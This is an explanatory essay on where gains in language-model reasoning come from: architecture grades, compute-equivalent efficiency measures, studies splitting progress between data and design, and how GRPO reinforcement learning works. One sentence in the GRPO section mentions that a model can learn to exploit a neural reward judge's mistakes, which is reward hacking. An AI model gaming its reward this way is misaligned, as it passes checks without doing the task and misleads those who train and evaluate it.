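# Will future gains in language-model reasoning come from reinforcement learning and better data, or from new architectures?

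## What exactly is being forecast, and how could it be measured?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by computing how likely each possible next word is, picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Since 2024 these programs have become much better at problems that take many steps, such as competition mathematics or fixing a bug in a large codebase, and forecasters disagree about where the next improvements will come from. One forecast is that most will come from practice on automatically checked problems and from better training text, while the design of the underlying network hardly changes. The other is that design changes will contribute at least as much. Which forecast is right depends a lot on what counts as a design change and what "most" is a share of, and people use both terms loosely.

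### How a language model produces an answer

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words that a fixed table turns into numbers. *From Conventional LLMs to Reasoning Models to Agents* (Raschka, 2026) gives the example of the prompt "The capital of Germany is", which becomes five numbers. The network turns these into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the program converts the scores into probabilities. It then draws a token at random according to those probabilities (nearly always "Berlin"), appends it to the prompt and runs the network again.

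The network is nearly always a transformer, a design from 2017. It is a stack of layers, also called blocks, and each token passes through the stack as a long list of numbers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings information from other tokens into each token's list, and then a feedforward network processes each list separately. How a layer processes its input depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. The architecture is the set of computations the network performs and the way information moves between them, which training does not change.

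Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token of a very large body of text, the corpus, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This produces a base model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. All later training is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RL from here on), the model attempts problems, an automatic check accepts or rejects each answer, and training makes answers like the accepted ones more likely.

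RL turned conventional language models into "reasoning models", which write longer responses. Raschka gives the example of a hiker who walks 12 miles north, 5 east and 12 south. A conventional model immediately answers that the hiker is 5 miles from the start. A reasoning model first writes out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought. It adds the distances to get 29 miles, rejects that figure because it is the length of the walk, then cancels north against south to get 5. Each token requires another run of the network, so a longer chain uses more inference compute, the computation used when a trained model answers. The extra compute improves accuracy. In results for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which Raschka reproduces, scores on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions rise with the length of the response.

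*Building Reasoning Models from the Ground Up* (Raschka, 2026) reports that almost all current models either are reasoning models or offer a reasoning mode, and it describes a reasoning model as a conventional model with additional RL. That step required no new architecture, which makes it plausible that future gains will come from RL and better data.

The training material does not have to come from people. Synthetic data is text, problems or solutions that a model or program has produced or rewritten. Distillation is a special case in which a "student" model trains on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". It is a cheap way to spread a capability to other models, but it needs a teacher that already exists, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that distillation cannot directly push the best models further.

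In this debate, "reasoning" means accuracy on test problems whose steps depend on one another, regardless of how the network produces its answers. Common tests are MATH and the harder FrontierMath for mathematics, SWE-bench Verified for code, and GPQA Diamond for science. Long tasks, in which a model works with tools through many steps, are usually measured by the time a skilled person would take to do them. None of these measures stays useful for long, because models approach the top score on benchmarks within a few years and developers can train towards them. A rise in the score may therefore overstate the rise in ability.

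### Four grades of architectural change

"New architecture" can mean anything from a replaced formula inside a layer to the end of the transformer. Four grades keep the cases apart.

| Grade | What changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Components of a layer | Normalisation, position encoding, activation function |
| 2 | Routing of information inside a transformer | Mixture of experts, sparse attention, linear attention |
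| 3 | Recurrent depth | The same layers run more than once for each token |
| 4 | The transformer itself, or next-token prediction | State-space models, text diffusion |

Grade 1 changes happen all the time. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka compares GPT-2, from 2019, with DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4, from 2024 and 2025. The later models encode word order differently and use another activation function (the formula that decides how strongly a unit responds), but their structure is very similar to GPT-2's. If changes this small counted, a forecast that the design would stay the same would have been wrong for years.

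A grade 2 change keeps the transformer but alters how information moves through it. In a mixture of experts, a layer holds many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. Sparse and linear attention reduce the work of relating tokens to one another. Standard attention relates every token to every other one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. Linear attention keeps a running memory of fixed size, so the work grows only in proportion to the length of the text, but everything the model has read must fit into that memory. Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs* describes two Chinese models, Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, that compromise by using three linear-attention layers for every layer of full attention. Grade 2 changes can save a great deal of computation but make reasoning worse. Another developer, MiniMax, adopted linear attention in its M1 model and dropped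 it in M2 after finding poor accuracy on reasoning and multi-turn conversations.

Recurrent depth, grade 3, passes a token's internal state through the same layers again before the model produces any output. In Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that Raschka analyzes, the state goes through the same 22 layers twice. This takes about as much computation as an ordinary 44-layer network but needs memory for the weights of only 22 layers. A chain of thought adds computation by writing out text, whereas the loop adds it before the next token appears. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Raschka wrote about it in September 2026, though he thought it highly likely.

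Grade 4 covers two quite different kinds of model. State-space models such as Mamba use no attention and carry a compressed state from token to token. Text diffusion models don't predict the next token but start from a text of blanks and fill in many of them at each pass. One such model, LLaDA, is still a transformer. It uses the architecture of Llama 3 but lets each token attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones.

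The border between grades 2 and 4 is a matter of judgement. Raschka classifies Qwen3-Next as a transformer with state-space parts and IBM's Granite 4.0 as a state-space model with transformer parts, but concedes that they could be grouped together. Manifold, a play-money prediction market, sets a rule for such cases in its question about artificial general intelligence, *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* A model counts as a transformer if attention does more than half of the mixing between tokens. Linear attention counts as attention, but recurrence and state-space operations do not. Three quarters of Qwen3-Next's layers use a form of linear attention that also updates a recurrent state, so the rule could classify them either way. In doubtful cases, the classification depends on how the developers describe their model.

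Whether a forecast is right can depend on which grade of change it refers to. Suppose the report about GPT-6 Astra is correct and the loop contributed a good part of the model's improvement. Astra would still be a transformer, and by Raschka's account it is still a reasoning model that RL has trained to write chains of thought. A forecast of "no new architecture" would then be right if it meant no grade 4 change, but wrong if it also ruled out grade 3 changes.

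Most public forecasting questions are at grade 4. Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) concerns the state of the art on 1 January 2027, and its 19 forecasters put the chance at 98%. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* copies a wager between the researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush on whether a "Transformer-like model" will lead on that date. Both questions would resolve "yes" if a looped transformer led, so even a near-certain forecast provides almost no evidence about grade 3.

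### Measuring an improvement in units of compute

Comparing the benefits of better data and a better architecture requires a common unit. The usual choice is training compute, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). A training recipe is everything about training except the amount of compute. If a new recipe needs only C/f(C) compute to match an old recipe's performance at compute C, then f(C) is the compute-equivalent gain. For example, if the old recipe needs 10¹⁹ FLOP to reach a certain score and the new one needs 2.5 × 10¹⁸, the gain is 10¹⁹ / (2.5 × 10¹⁸) = 4.

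In practice, researchers estimate how much compute a new recipe saves by comparing two curves. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with each recipe at several compute budgets and plotted their test scores against compute. They took the reference recipe's score at one budget, found the smallest budget at which the other recipe's curve reaches that score, and divided the first budget by the second. The research organisation Epoch AI describes this as a shift of the curve to the left. If the shift is fourfold everywhere, a developer using the new recipe with 1e19 FLOP gets the same score as the reference recipe with 4e19 FLOP.

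It need not be the same everywhere. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared transformers with the LSTM, an older kind of network that carries a memory from one token to the next. They measured the loss, a number for how badly a model predicts text, and subtracted the part that no model could remove. What remained shrank as a power of compute in both cases, roughly as C^−0.067 for the LSTM and C^−0.093 for the transformer. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives

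f(C) = constant × C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ constant × C^0.28.

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the gain by about 1.9. This fits the measured gains, which are 7.9 at a remaining loss of 3.4 and 29 at a remaining loss of 2.5. The LSTM needs about a hundred times more compute to reach the lower loss than the higher one. If the recipes in the earlier example differed in the same way, the gain of 4 at 1e19 FLOP would be about 14 at 1e21.

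Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls such improvements "scale-dependent". They are hard to measure because outsiders can afford only small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues used models with fewer than 30 million weights, and their extrapolation to 2023 budgets is fragile. If the curves are held fixed at the small end, changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% raises the estimated total gain about tenfold or lowers it about sevenfold.

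Scale dependence also makes the rate of progress depend on the baseline. The same paper describes a hypothetical series of mixture-of-experts transformers that are identical except that each is trained with more compute than the last. The gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but stays at 2 when measured against an ordinary transformer, which means no progress. An annual rate of "algorithmic progress" is therefore interpretable only if the baseline algorithm is named.

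The measure has further gaps when applied to reasoning. Loss can't be used to compare two corpora, because each corpus sets its own prediction task. Patel and Han had to average ten fairly easy benchmarks instead, and they expect that tests of coding or problem-solving would have given very different numbers. If the old recipe levels off below the new one's score, no amount of compute makes them equal, so f(C) is undefined. C also covers only training compute. If a model improves by writing chains of thought ten times as long, the measure counts the full improvement but not the compute used to generate the extra tokens.

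With distillation, the measured efficiency gain also depends on whether the teacher's training compute is counted. DistilBERT, an early distilled model that Epoch AI uses as an example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. That is a more than thirtyfold gain if only the student is counted, but training both models took 103% of the compute used to train the teacher alone.

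### Three meanings of "mainly"

Even if all the gains were measured well, the claim that future progress will come mainly from RL and data could still mean three things.

The forecast could be a claim about which source contributes the largest share of measured efficiency gains. These gains multiply, so it is natural to split them by counting doublings. If better data improves efficiency by a factor of 8 and a better architecture by a factor of 4, the total is a factor of 32, or five doublings. Data accounts for three of the five, or 60%.

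More often, people mean the improvement from one flagship model to the next. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of logic puzzles and generalisation, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. Raschka discusses possible causes including recurrent depth, better training data and recipes, and RL practice in operating a computer. Nobody outside OpenAI can test these by retraining Astra with one of them reverted. This comparison also doesn't control for training compute, as an efficiency measure would, and compute could turn out to be a larger cause than either data or architecture.

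The remaining sense is a lever without which progress would stop. Patel and Han found larger efficiency gains from data than from model changes in pretraining, but they warn against concluding that the model work mattered less. They think it mainly made larger amounts of compute usable, by preventing training runs from becoming unstable, running out of memory or becoming too slow. Several levers can be indispensable in this sense at once, so the question of which is the main one has no answer.

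Even the two senses that do involve shares break down when levers reinforce each other. Take invented scores on a mathematics test, for an old and a new corpus, each with and without RL:

| | Without RL | With RL |
|---|---|---|
| Old corpus | 20 | 20 |
| New corpus | 30 | 60 |

The whole improvement is 40 points. If the corpus is added first, it contributes 10 points and RL then contributes 30, or 75% of the total. If RL is added first, it contributes nothing, so all 40 points are credited to the corpus. Averaging over the two orders gives RL 37.5%, but that is a convention, and no experiment could show it to be the true share.

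The zero in the example is only a slight exaggeration. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that RL began to work on language models partly because base models had become good enough to earn some reward on their own. If a model never solves a problem, RL has nothing to reinforce. Epoch AI similarly argues that reasoning training would plausibly have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2 but is probably very important at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

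Levers can also overlap, in which case multiplying their separate gains overstates their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues measured the gains from individual changes between the LSTM and a modern transformer. Multiplied together, these came to 21.7, but making all the changes at once gave a gain of only 7.9. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The hybrid might run worse than the original Model T, so comparing it with the modern car would overstate the modern engine's contribution.

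One can test whether shares make sense for a given pair of levers by training every combination. Patel and Han crossed seven model recipes with seven corpora at a budget of 3.16e18 FLOP. Adding a recipe effect to a corpus effect explained 88% of the variation in scores, so the two levers were close to independent at that small scale, with one run per combination. Their grid did not include RL, where Millidge's argument implies the interaction would be strongest.

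## How much of past progress came from data, and how much from architecture?

Researchers have studied past progress in two ways. Some fit equations to the published results of hundreds of models, while others rebuild old training recipes and run them against new ones. Their main results conflict, with researchers attributing most of the gain to a single change of architecture in one set of experiments and to better text in another.

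### Eleven years of models in one equation

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models on three standard collections of test text, two of them drawn from Wikipedia. They found that the training compute needed to reach a given loss on these texts halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months.

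Their starting point was a known scaling law, in which the loss L falls as the number of weights N and the number of training tokens D grow. They then let both terms shrink with the calendar year Y:

L = (A / N^α) · e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) · e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

A later model therefore performs as if it had more weights and more training data than it has. Its effective size grows at a rate of a/α per year and its effective data at b/β. Compute is proportional to model size times data, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates. The fitted values are a = 0.004, α = 0.068, b = 0.036 and β = 0.040, which gives 0.06 + 0.90 = 0.96 per year. At that rate, effective compute doubles every (ln 2)/0.96 = 0.72 years, or a little under 9 months, close to the paper's median of 8.4 months.

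Only the date represents progress in this equation. If a new optimizer, a new kind of attention and a cleaner corpus all appear in 2020, the fit can't separate their effects. Taken literally, the coefficients imply that nearly all the progress came from the use of data, but the confidence intervals for a and b both include zero. When one estimate is higher, the other tends to be lower, so only their combined effect is well determined. Even a precise value of b wouldn't settle the question. As Ho and colleagues point out, a model may need less data because the data improved or because the algorithm learns more from the same data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this kind of estimate to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that measured inputs leave unexplained. Economists call this residual productivity, but they can't determine what it consists of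 from the number alone.

The fit also assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that developers choose their compute partly based on how good their algorithms are. If better developers train larger models, the fit attributes part of their skill to compute and underestimates progress, whereas it overestimates progress if they train smaller ones. Ho accepts the criticism in a later essay for Epoch AI and writes that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than his paper estimated.

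Newer estimates use benchmark scores instead of loss, but they are little more certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the yearly efficiency gain at 4x to 8x, depending on the reference models and the definition of progress, and one of its intervals runs from 1x to 10x. It also has to assume that gains are the same at every scale, because there isn't enough data to test this.

Ho's best guess is now that language models become about 10x as efficient each year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. He finds this hard to reconcile with the algorithms of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which don't look that different even though DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years later and should be about a million times as efficient at that rate. He thinks better data and a few design changes whose value grows with the amount of compute both help explain the gap.

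### Rebuilding the gain from its parts

To test the second explanation, Gundlach and colleagues took a transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. A newer activation function reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, a newer way of encoding word order by 1.44, normalising before each block instead of after it by 1.87, and the AdamW optimizer by 1.67 compared with its simpler predecessor. Changing the learning-rate schedule made almost no difference.

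These gains are small, and because they overlap, all the changes since the LSTM together reduced the compute needed by 7.9x, not the 21.7x expected if they were independent. Within the transformer, undoing four components at once raised the compute needed by only 1.33x, rather than the 3.55x expected from measuring each one separately. Multiplying the 7.9x by estimates from the literature for mixture of experts (2x), datasets (3x) and tokenizers (1.6x) gives a total of about 76x at small scale, compared with 22,000x in the decade-long extrapolation from Ho and colleagues.

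Most of the difference comes from scale. The LSTM's disadvantage grows from 7.9x to 29x as the target loss falls, whereas early and modern transformers improve at almost the same rate with compute. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives a 352x efficiency gain from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer.

Developers gained another 3.7x by correcting how they divide compute between model size and training text. Under a rule published in 2020, they put most of any extra compute into a larger model. Under the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022, they increase model size and the amount of text in equal proportion, which helps most in very large runs. This change is neither an improvement in data quality nor a new architecture. Mixture of experts and the small components supply the remaining 2.6x, for a total of 3,360x.

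Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the total, counted in logarithms, to the two scale-dependent changes. The published factors confirm it:

ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360) = 7.17 / 8.12 = 0.88

Replacing the LSTM with the transformer in 2017, a grade 4 change in the grades used earlier, accounts for 72% on its own. All the later changes to the transformer's design that the reconstruction includes add up to 12%. People who expect much from new architectures and people who think the design hardly matters any more can both cite these figures.

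The 12% may be too low. Forethought points to two studies in which the advantage of mixture of experts grows with compute, whereas the reconstruction uses a constant 2x. One study estimates the advantage at 7x for 10²² FLOP, and the other at 20x for 10²⁰ FLOP. If either is right, grade 2 changes have contributed considerably more than the total suggests.

The 352x is also the least certain number in the calculation, because it depends on the fragile extrapolation described earlier. Epoch AI objects to extending the curves about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. The ranking is more robust than the size of the gain, since the two scale-dependent changes account for more than half of the log gains at every slope that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

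The reconstruction falls short of Ho's 22,000x by a factor of 6.5, but that factor is not an upper limit on data's contribution. Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same corpus and did no experiments with datasets. Both totals also measure loss, which responds only weakly to improvements in data.

### Crossing old recipes with new corpora

Patel and Han did vary the data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and one public corpus, from OpenWebText to Ultra-FineWeb. OpenWebText contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Ultra-FineWeb is far larger and was filtered by a classifier that predicts which text will improve a model. They trained models at compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and looked for the best balance between model size and training tokens at each budget.

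At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han describe the gain from data as 3.24 times as large, which is the ratio of the two factors. The gap is narrower when counted in doublings, with about 3.6 from data and 1.9 from recipes, so data accounts for 65% of the total.

Multiplying the separate gains of 12.0x and 3.7x gives about 44x, which overstates their combined effect. Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57x a year from the 2019 combination to the 2025 one, which compounds to about 15x over six years. That is about a third of the product, a shortfall similar to the one Gundlach and colleagues found among components.

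As in the invented example earlier, the shares depend on whether data or recipes are credited first. Data has the larger share either way, but its lead could be very large or very small. If data is credited with its full 12.0x, recipes add only 15/12, or 1.25x, and data accounts for 92% of the log gain. If recipes are credited with their full 3.7x, data adds about 4x and accounts for 52%.

The shortfall is compatible with the grid described earlier, in which separate recipe and corpus effects explained 88% of the variation in scores (unrelated to the 88% above), because scores and compute savings are different quantities. Independent effects on the score become savings that multiply only if the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, at the same slope for every combination of recipe and corpus. The slopes can differ and the lines can bend, particularly in small runs where scores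 are still close to guessing. The grid's 88% also comes from a smaller budget than the 12.0x and 3.7x.

Patel and Han define model improvements fairly narrowly. Between GPT-2 and OLMo-2 they list changes to the optimizer, learning-rate schedule, initialisation, position encoding, normalisation and activation function. The first three are training settings, and the last three are grade 1 architecture changes. The list leaves out mixture of experts, sparse attention and recurrent depth, and the comparison begins two years after the transformer appeared. Every run also used the same context length and tokenizer, so the experiment could not measure improvements in those. It is therefore evidence that data contributed more than small adjustments to a transformer, but it does not test larger changes.

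The 12.0x may also not carry over to a frontier model. Poor text does a lot of harm to a small model because the model has little capacity. Patel and Han suspect that a large model can absorb nearly everything useful and tolerate the rest, and Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until unfiltered data works best. Most of the corpora are selected from the same web scrape, and none tests what synthetic data could add. Small runs can also understate gains from architecture, because normalisation that keeps a months-long run from collapsing shows almost no benefit in a run too short to collapse.

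The results also depend on the choice of test. The Pile draws on 22 curated sources, including research papers, computer code and legal opinions, but models trained on it scored much worse than models trained on the older and smaller OpenWebText. Patel and Han suspect that such specialized material does little to help models answer multiple-choice questions written in ordinary English. The ranking might well be reversed on a programming test.

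### What released models suggest

Millidge argued in 2025, before this experiment, that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. His main example is Qwen3, which performs far better than Llama 2 even though he describes their architecture and training setup as practically identical. He attributes the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and, above all, much closer to what developers test. He says Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages. Developers also spend heavily on data. Millidge puts the revenue of the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI at around $1 billion each.

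He presented this as a judgement from experience, without detailed evidence. The Qwen3 example doesn't separate the quality of the corpus from its size or from the extra compute used to train on it. He proposed testing this by training old and new recipes on old and new data at fixed compute. Patel and Han's grid is close to that test at small scale, and its results support the direction of his claim. He also thought architecture had begun to matter more again in 2025, citing DeepSeek's compressed form of attention and Google's Gemma 3n.

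Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, tries to break down the whole gain by source. Apart from the transformer, he estimates that better architectures, optimizers and similar changes to the learning algorithm have improved efficiency by less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year. He lists data separately, along with methods that make long texts practical to process, engineering that uses chips better, and changes such as RL that he doesn't think an efficiency figure can capture.

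Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2's score on a set of knowledge and reasoning tasks. Training it costs $73, against about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a reduction of roughly 600x. Byrnes suggests that 6x came from cheaper hardware, 5x from learning algorithms, 2.5x from engineering and 8x from data. Excluding hardware, the reduction is 100x, and data accounts for 45% of it on a logarithmic scale, the largest share. But he proposed these factors to show that his account could fit the total, and did not measure them.

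One reader of the essay objected that Gundlach and colleagues tested about six innovations when the field has produced more than 40, including the Muon optimizer, which the reader credits with a gain of about 2x. A co-author replied that their paper covers developments only up to the first half of 2023 and that the later ones are important. The reader also cited Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model that used about a tenth of the compute of two model families from 2023 to reach the same score on a commonsense test. Byrnes noticed that Gopher's corpus contained 20 times as much text from books. Either better methods or better books could explain the published scores.

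*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), the largest statistical study of recent models, finds that compute outweighs both data and architecture. It analyzed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, relating each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, to its training compute, release period and developer. Progress shared by the whole field raised compute efficiency 7.5x over the period. Some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as a typical small developer. Even among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as compute-efficient as those at the 10th.

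Compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold over the same period, far more than any of these factors. It accounts for more than the entire rise in score from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. Shared progress and developer effects add a little to the score, while GPT-4.5's poor efficiency compared with OpenAI's other models lowers it. The paper concludes that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. GPT-4.5's training compute is an outside estimate, but compute remains the dominant factor when models with such estimates are excluded.

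The regression doesn't divide the remainder between data and architecture. The developer effect includes high-quality datasets and teacher models for distillation, along with everything else a company does well, while the benefit of well-chosen fine-tuning data is part of the individual model's effect. The quantity of data counts as compute, because Mertens and colleagues calculate compute as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens.

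### Why the answers conflict

Architecture accounted for the largest share of the gains in the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest, running since 2024, to train a model of GPT-2's smallest size to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. This finding comes from an analysis that used Anthropic's model Claude to put each record into a single category, based on the contest's log of what changed. "Architecture" here again means small changes such as activation functions and extra connections between layers. Almost all the speedup came from doing fewer operations, with only about 1.1x from running them faster.

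Contestants have to use the same corpus, so data could not have won. The main sources differ in just this respect, and in what they count as performance:

| Source | Period | What could vary | Measure | Largest contributor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Architecture and training settings | Loss on one corpus | LSTM to transformer |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Corpus, small design changes, training settings | Ten easy benchmarks | Corpus |
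| NanoGPT speedrun | 2024–2026 | Small design changes and training settings | Loss on one corpus | Architecture |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2022–2025 | Everything, without experimental control | MMLU-Pro | Training compute |

Loss on a fixed text measures only how well a model predicts that text. Suppose a developer replaces half of a general web corpus with mathematics textbooks. The model will probably get better at mathematics, but its loss on ordinary web pages may rise because it has seen fewer of them. If so, the new corpus would look worse by that measure, despite the improvement in mathematics. The estimate from Ho and colleagues has the same limitation, because new training data lowers their measure only as far as it helps a model predict Wikipedia or the third test text.

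Benchmarks err in the other direction, since a developer can choose training text that resembles the questions. Millidge concedes that Llama 2 probably knows more than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that, so Qwen3's specialisation shows up as pure gain. Some of the 12.0x in Patel and Han's experiment could likewise come from corpora that have moved closer to school-style questions. Because of this effect, researchers who compare architectures train them on the same data. In the runs that *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites, models trained on three public corpora with the same budget differ by 7 points on a ten-task average, which is more than the gain from the architectural change under study.

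"Data" also covers several things. The speedrun analysis estimates that data would add roughly another 10x to the gains since GPT-2, judging by how few tokens modern replications need. Much of this could come from how developers use the text, since OpenAI seems to have trained GPT-2 on a small corpus about ten times over, while replications usually train once on a larger one. The analysis estimates that quality alone accounts for 2x to 4x. Two people who accept these estimates will still disagree about how much past progress came from data if one counts the whole 10x and the other counts only the gain from quality.

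Estimates of design progress since the transformer are closer to one another than the headlines suggest. Patel and Han's experiment found that recipes improved by 1.24x a year. Byrnes estimates about 1.3x, and the speedrun analysis gives 1.6x at GPT-2's scale, including tricks that may not work in larger models. Data improved by 1.51x a year in Patel and Han's experiment. Most plausibly, architecture produced most of the gains up to about 2018, through the switch to the transformer, and data has since contributed at least as much as the smaller design changes that followed. There is too little evidence to judge grade 2 changes at frontier scale.

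### How far this bears on reasoning

This evidence all concerns pretraining, or models whose gains come mostly from it. Loss and scores on easy multiple-choice questions are weak evidence of whether a model can complete a long proof. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because their data do not include the compute used while answering. When those models are included, scale explains less of the progress at the frontier, though it remains the largest factor. Patel and Han themselves say pretraining is not the most important part of recent progress, because so many of the gains of the last two years came from RL.

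Mertens and colleagues also analyzed results on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, which is the closest these studies come to measuring reasoning. Shared progress was worth 11x on this test, compared with 7.5x on the broader one. After allowing for developer and date, the efficiency gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of models was 186x, compared with 41x on the broader test. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers deliberately targeted mathematics. Architecture is unlikely to explain so wide a gap, since models from one developer often share most of their design. Targeted data and fine-tuning are more likely explanations, so the case for data is probably stronger for mathematics than for predicting text in general.

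None of these experiments trained the same base models with and without RL, so we don't know how much of a pretraining gain survives RL. A better base model gives RL more correct attempts to reinforce, so a 12x saving in pretraining might be worth more than 12x after RL. It might also be worth less, if RL would have taught the same skills anyway. The experiments also didn't include recurrent depth, so the small gains from grade 1 changes since 2017 are weak evidence about what a looped transformer could add.

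## How does reinforcement learning change the way a model reasons?

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, made the RL recipe behind today's reasoning models public in January 2025, and the recipe has since become standard. Researchers agree on how it works but not on whether it teaches models new ways of reasoning. If it does, RL alone could keep improving models for a long time. If it mainly makes a model use the reasoning it learned in pretraining more often, further gains will depend on better base models.

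### One training step

DeepSeek trained its first model of this kind, R1-Zero, from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base and used no worked solutions during RL. The algorithm was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from 2024. In each step, the model generates several answers to each question in a batch, choosing tokens partly at random so the answers differ. DeepSeek used 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, or 512 answers a step.

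A program then gives every answer a reward. For mathematics, it checks the final result against the correct one, and for code, it runs a set of tests. DeepSeek also rewarded answers that put the reasoning in one marked section and the result in another. It didn't use a neural network to judge the reasoning, because a model can learn to exploit that network's mistakes.

Next, the algorithm computes each answer's advantage, which compares its reward with those of the rest of the group:

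A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, G is the number of answers in the group, and std is the standard deviation. Suppose the model answers a question eight times, and the two correct answers each get a reward of 1 while the six wrong ones get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. If only one of the eight were correct, its advantage would be +2.65, because a correct answer gets a larger advantage when fewer answers in the group are correct.

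Finally, training updates the weights. This raises the probability of each token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of each token in answers with a negative advantage, in proportion to the advantage's size. Two limits keep a few lucky answers from distorting the model. The algorithm stops adjusting a token's probability once it is too far from what it was when the model wrote the answer, and a penalty discourages drift from an earlier copy of the model.

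R1-Zero went through 10,400 of these steps. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also became much longer, with more checking and more switching between methods, although the training didn't directly reward either. The answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek added stages of supervised fine-tuning and further RL to produce the model it released as R1.

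### When the reward gives no guidance

If all eight answers fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that question. In groups of 16 attempts, a model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts will fail every attempt in 85% of groups (0.99¹⁶ = 0.85). At one success in 10,000 attempts, that rises to 99.8%. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) filtered out problems that the model always or never solved, and the model improved faster. Filtering saves compute, but it doesn't help the model learn the problems it never solves.

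Hints might help a model learn from problems it almost never solves. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on such physics problems and supplied each problem's physical setup as a hint in five different ways. The success rate on a problem rose only after the model had produced a correct answer to it. On new problems, the hints had no demonstrable benefit over reinforcement learning without hints, although the run was small.

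Even when some answers succeed, the reward doesn't show which of their steps were responsible, a problem called credit assignment. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If a correct answer of 6,000 tokens contains a mistake that the model later corrected, training also reinforces the mistake. It also discourages the good steps in an answer that failed at the end. Training can distinguish the useful tokens only over many answers, because they occur more often in the correct ones.

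RL may improve reasoning by changing only a small share of the tokens a model writes. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a 4-billion-parameter base model with a version of it that they had trained with RL. On 120 AIME problems, the base model was right 10.0% of the time and the RL model 19.3%. They then let the base model write the answers but substituted the RL model's top choice of token wherever the two models' top choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, raised accuracy to 18.4% and so recovered 90.5% of the gain from RL. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the RL model's usual opening, produced 35% of the gain on its own.

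Reinforcement learning changed a few of the model's decisions that had large effects on the text that followed, even though the training signal treated every token in an answer alike.

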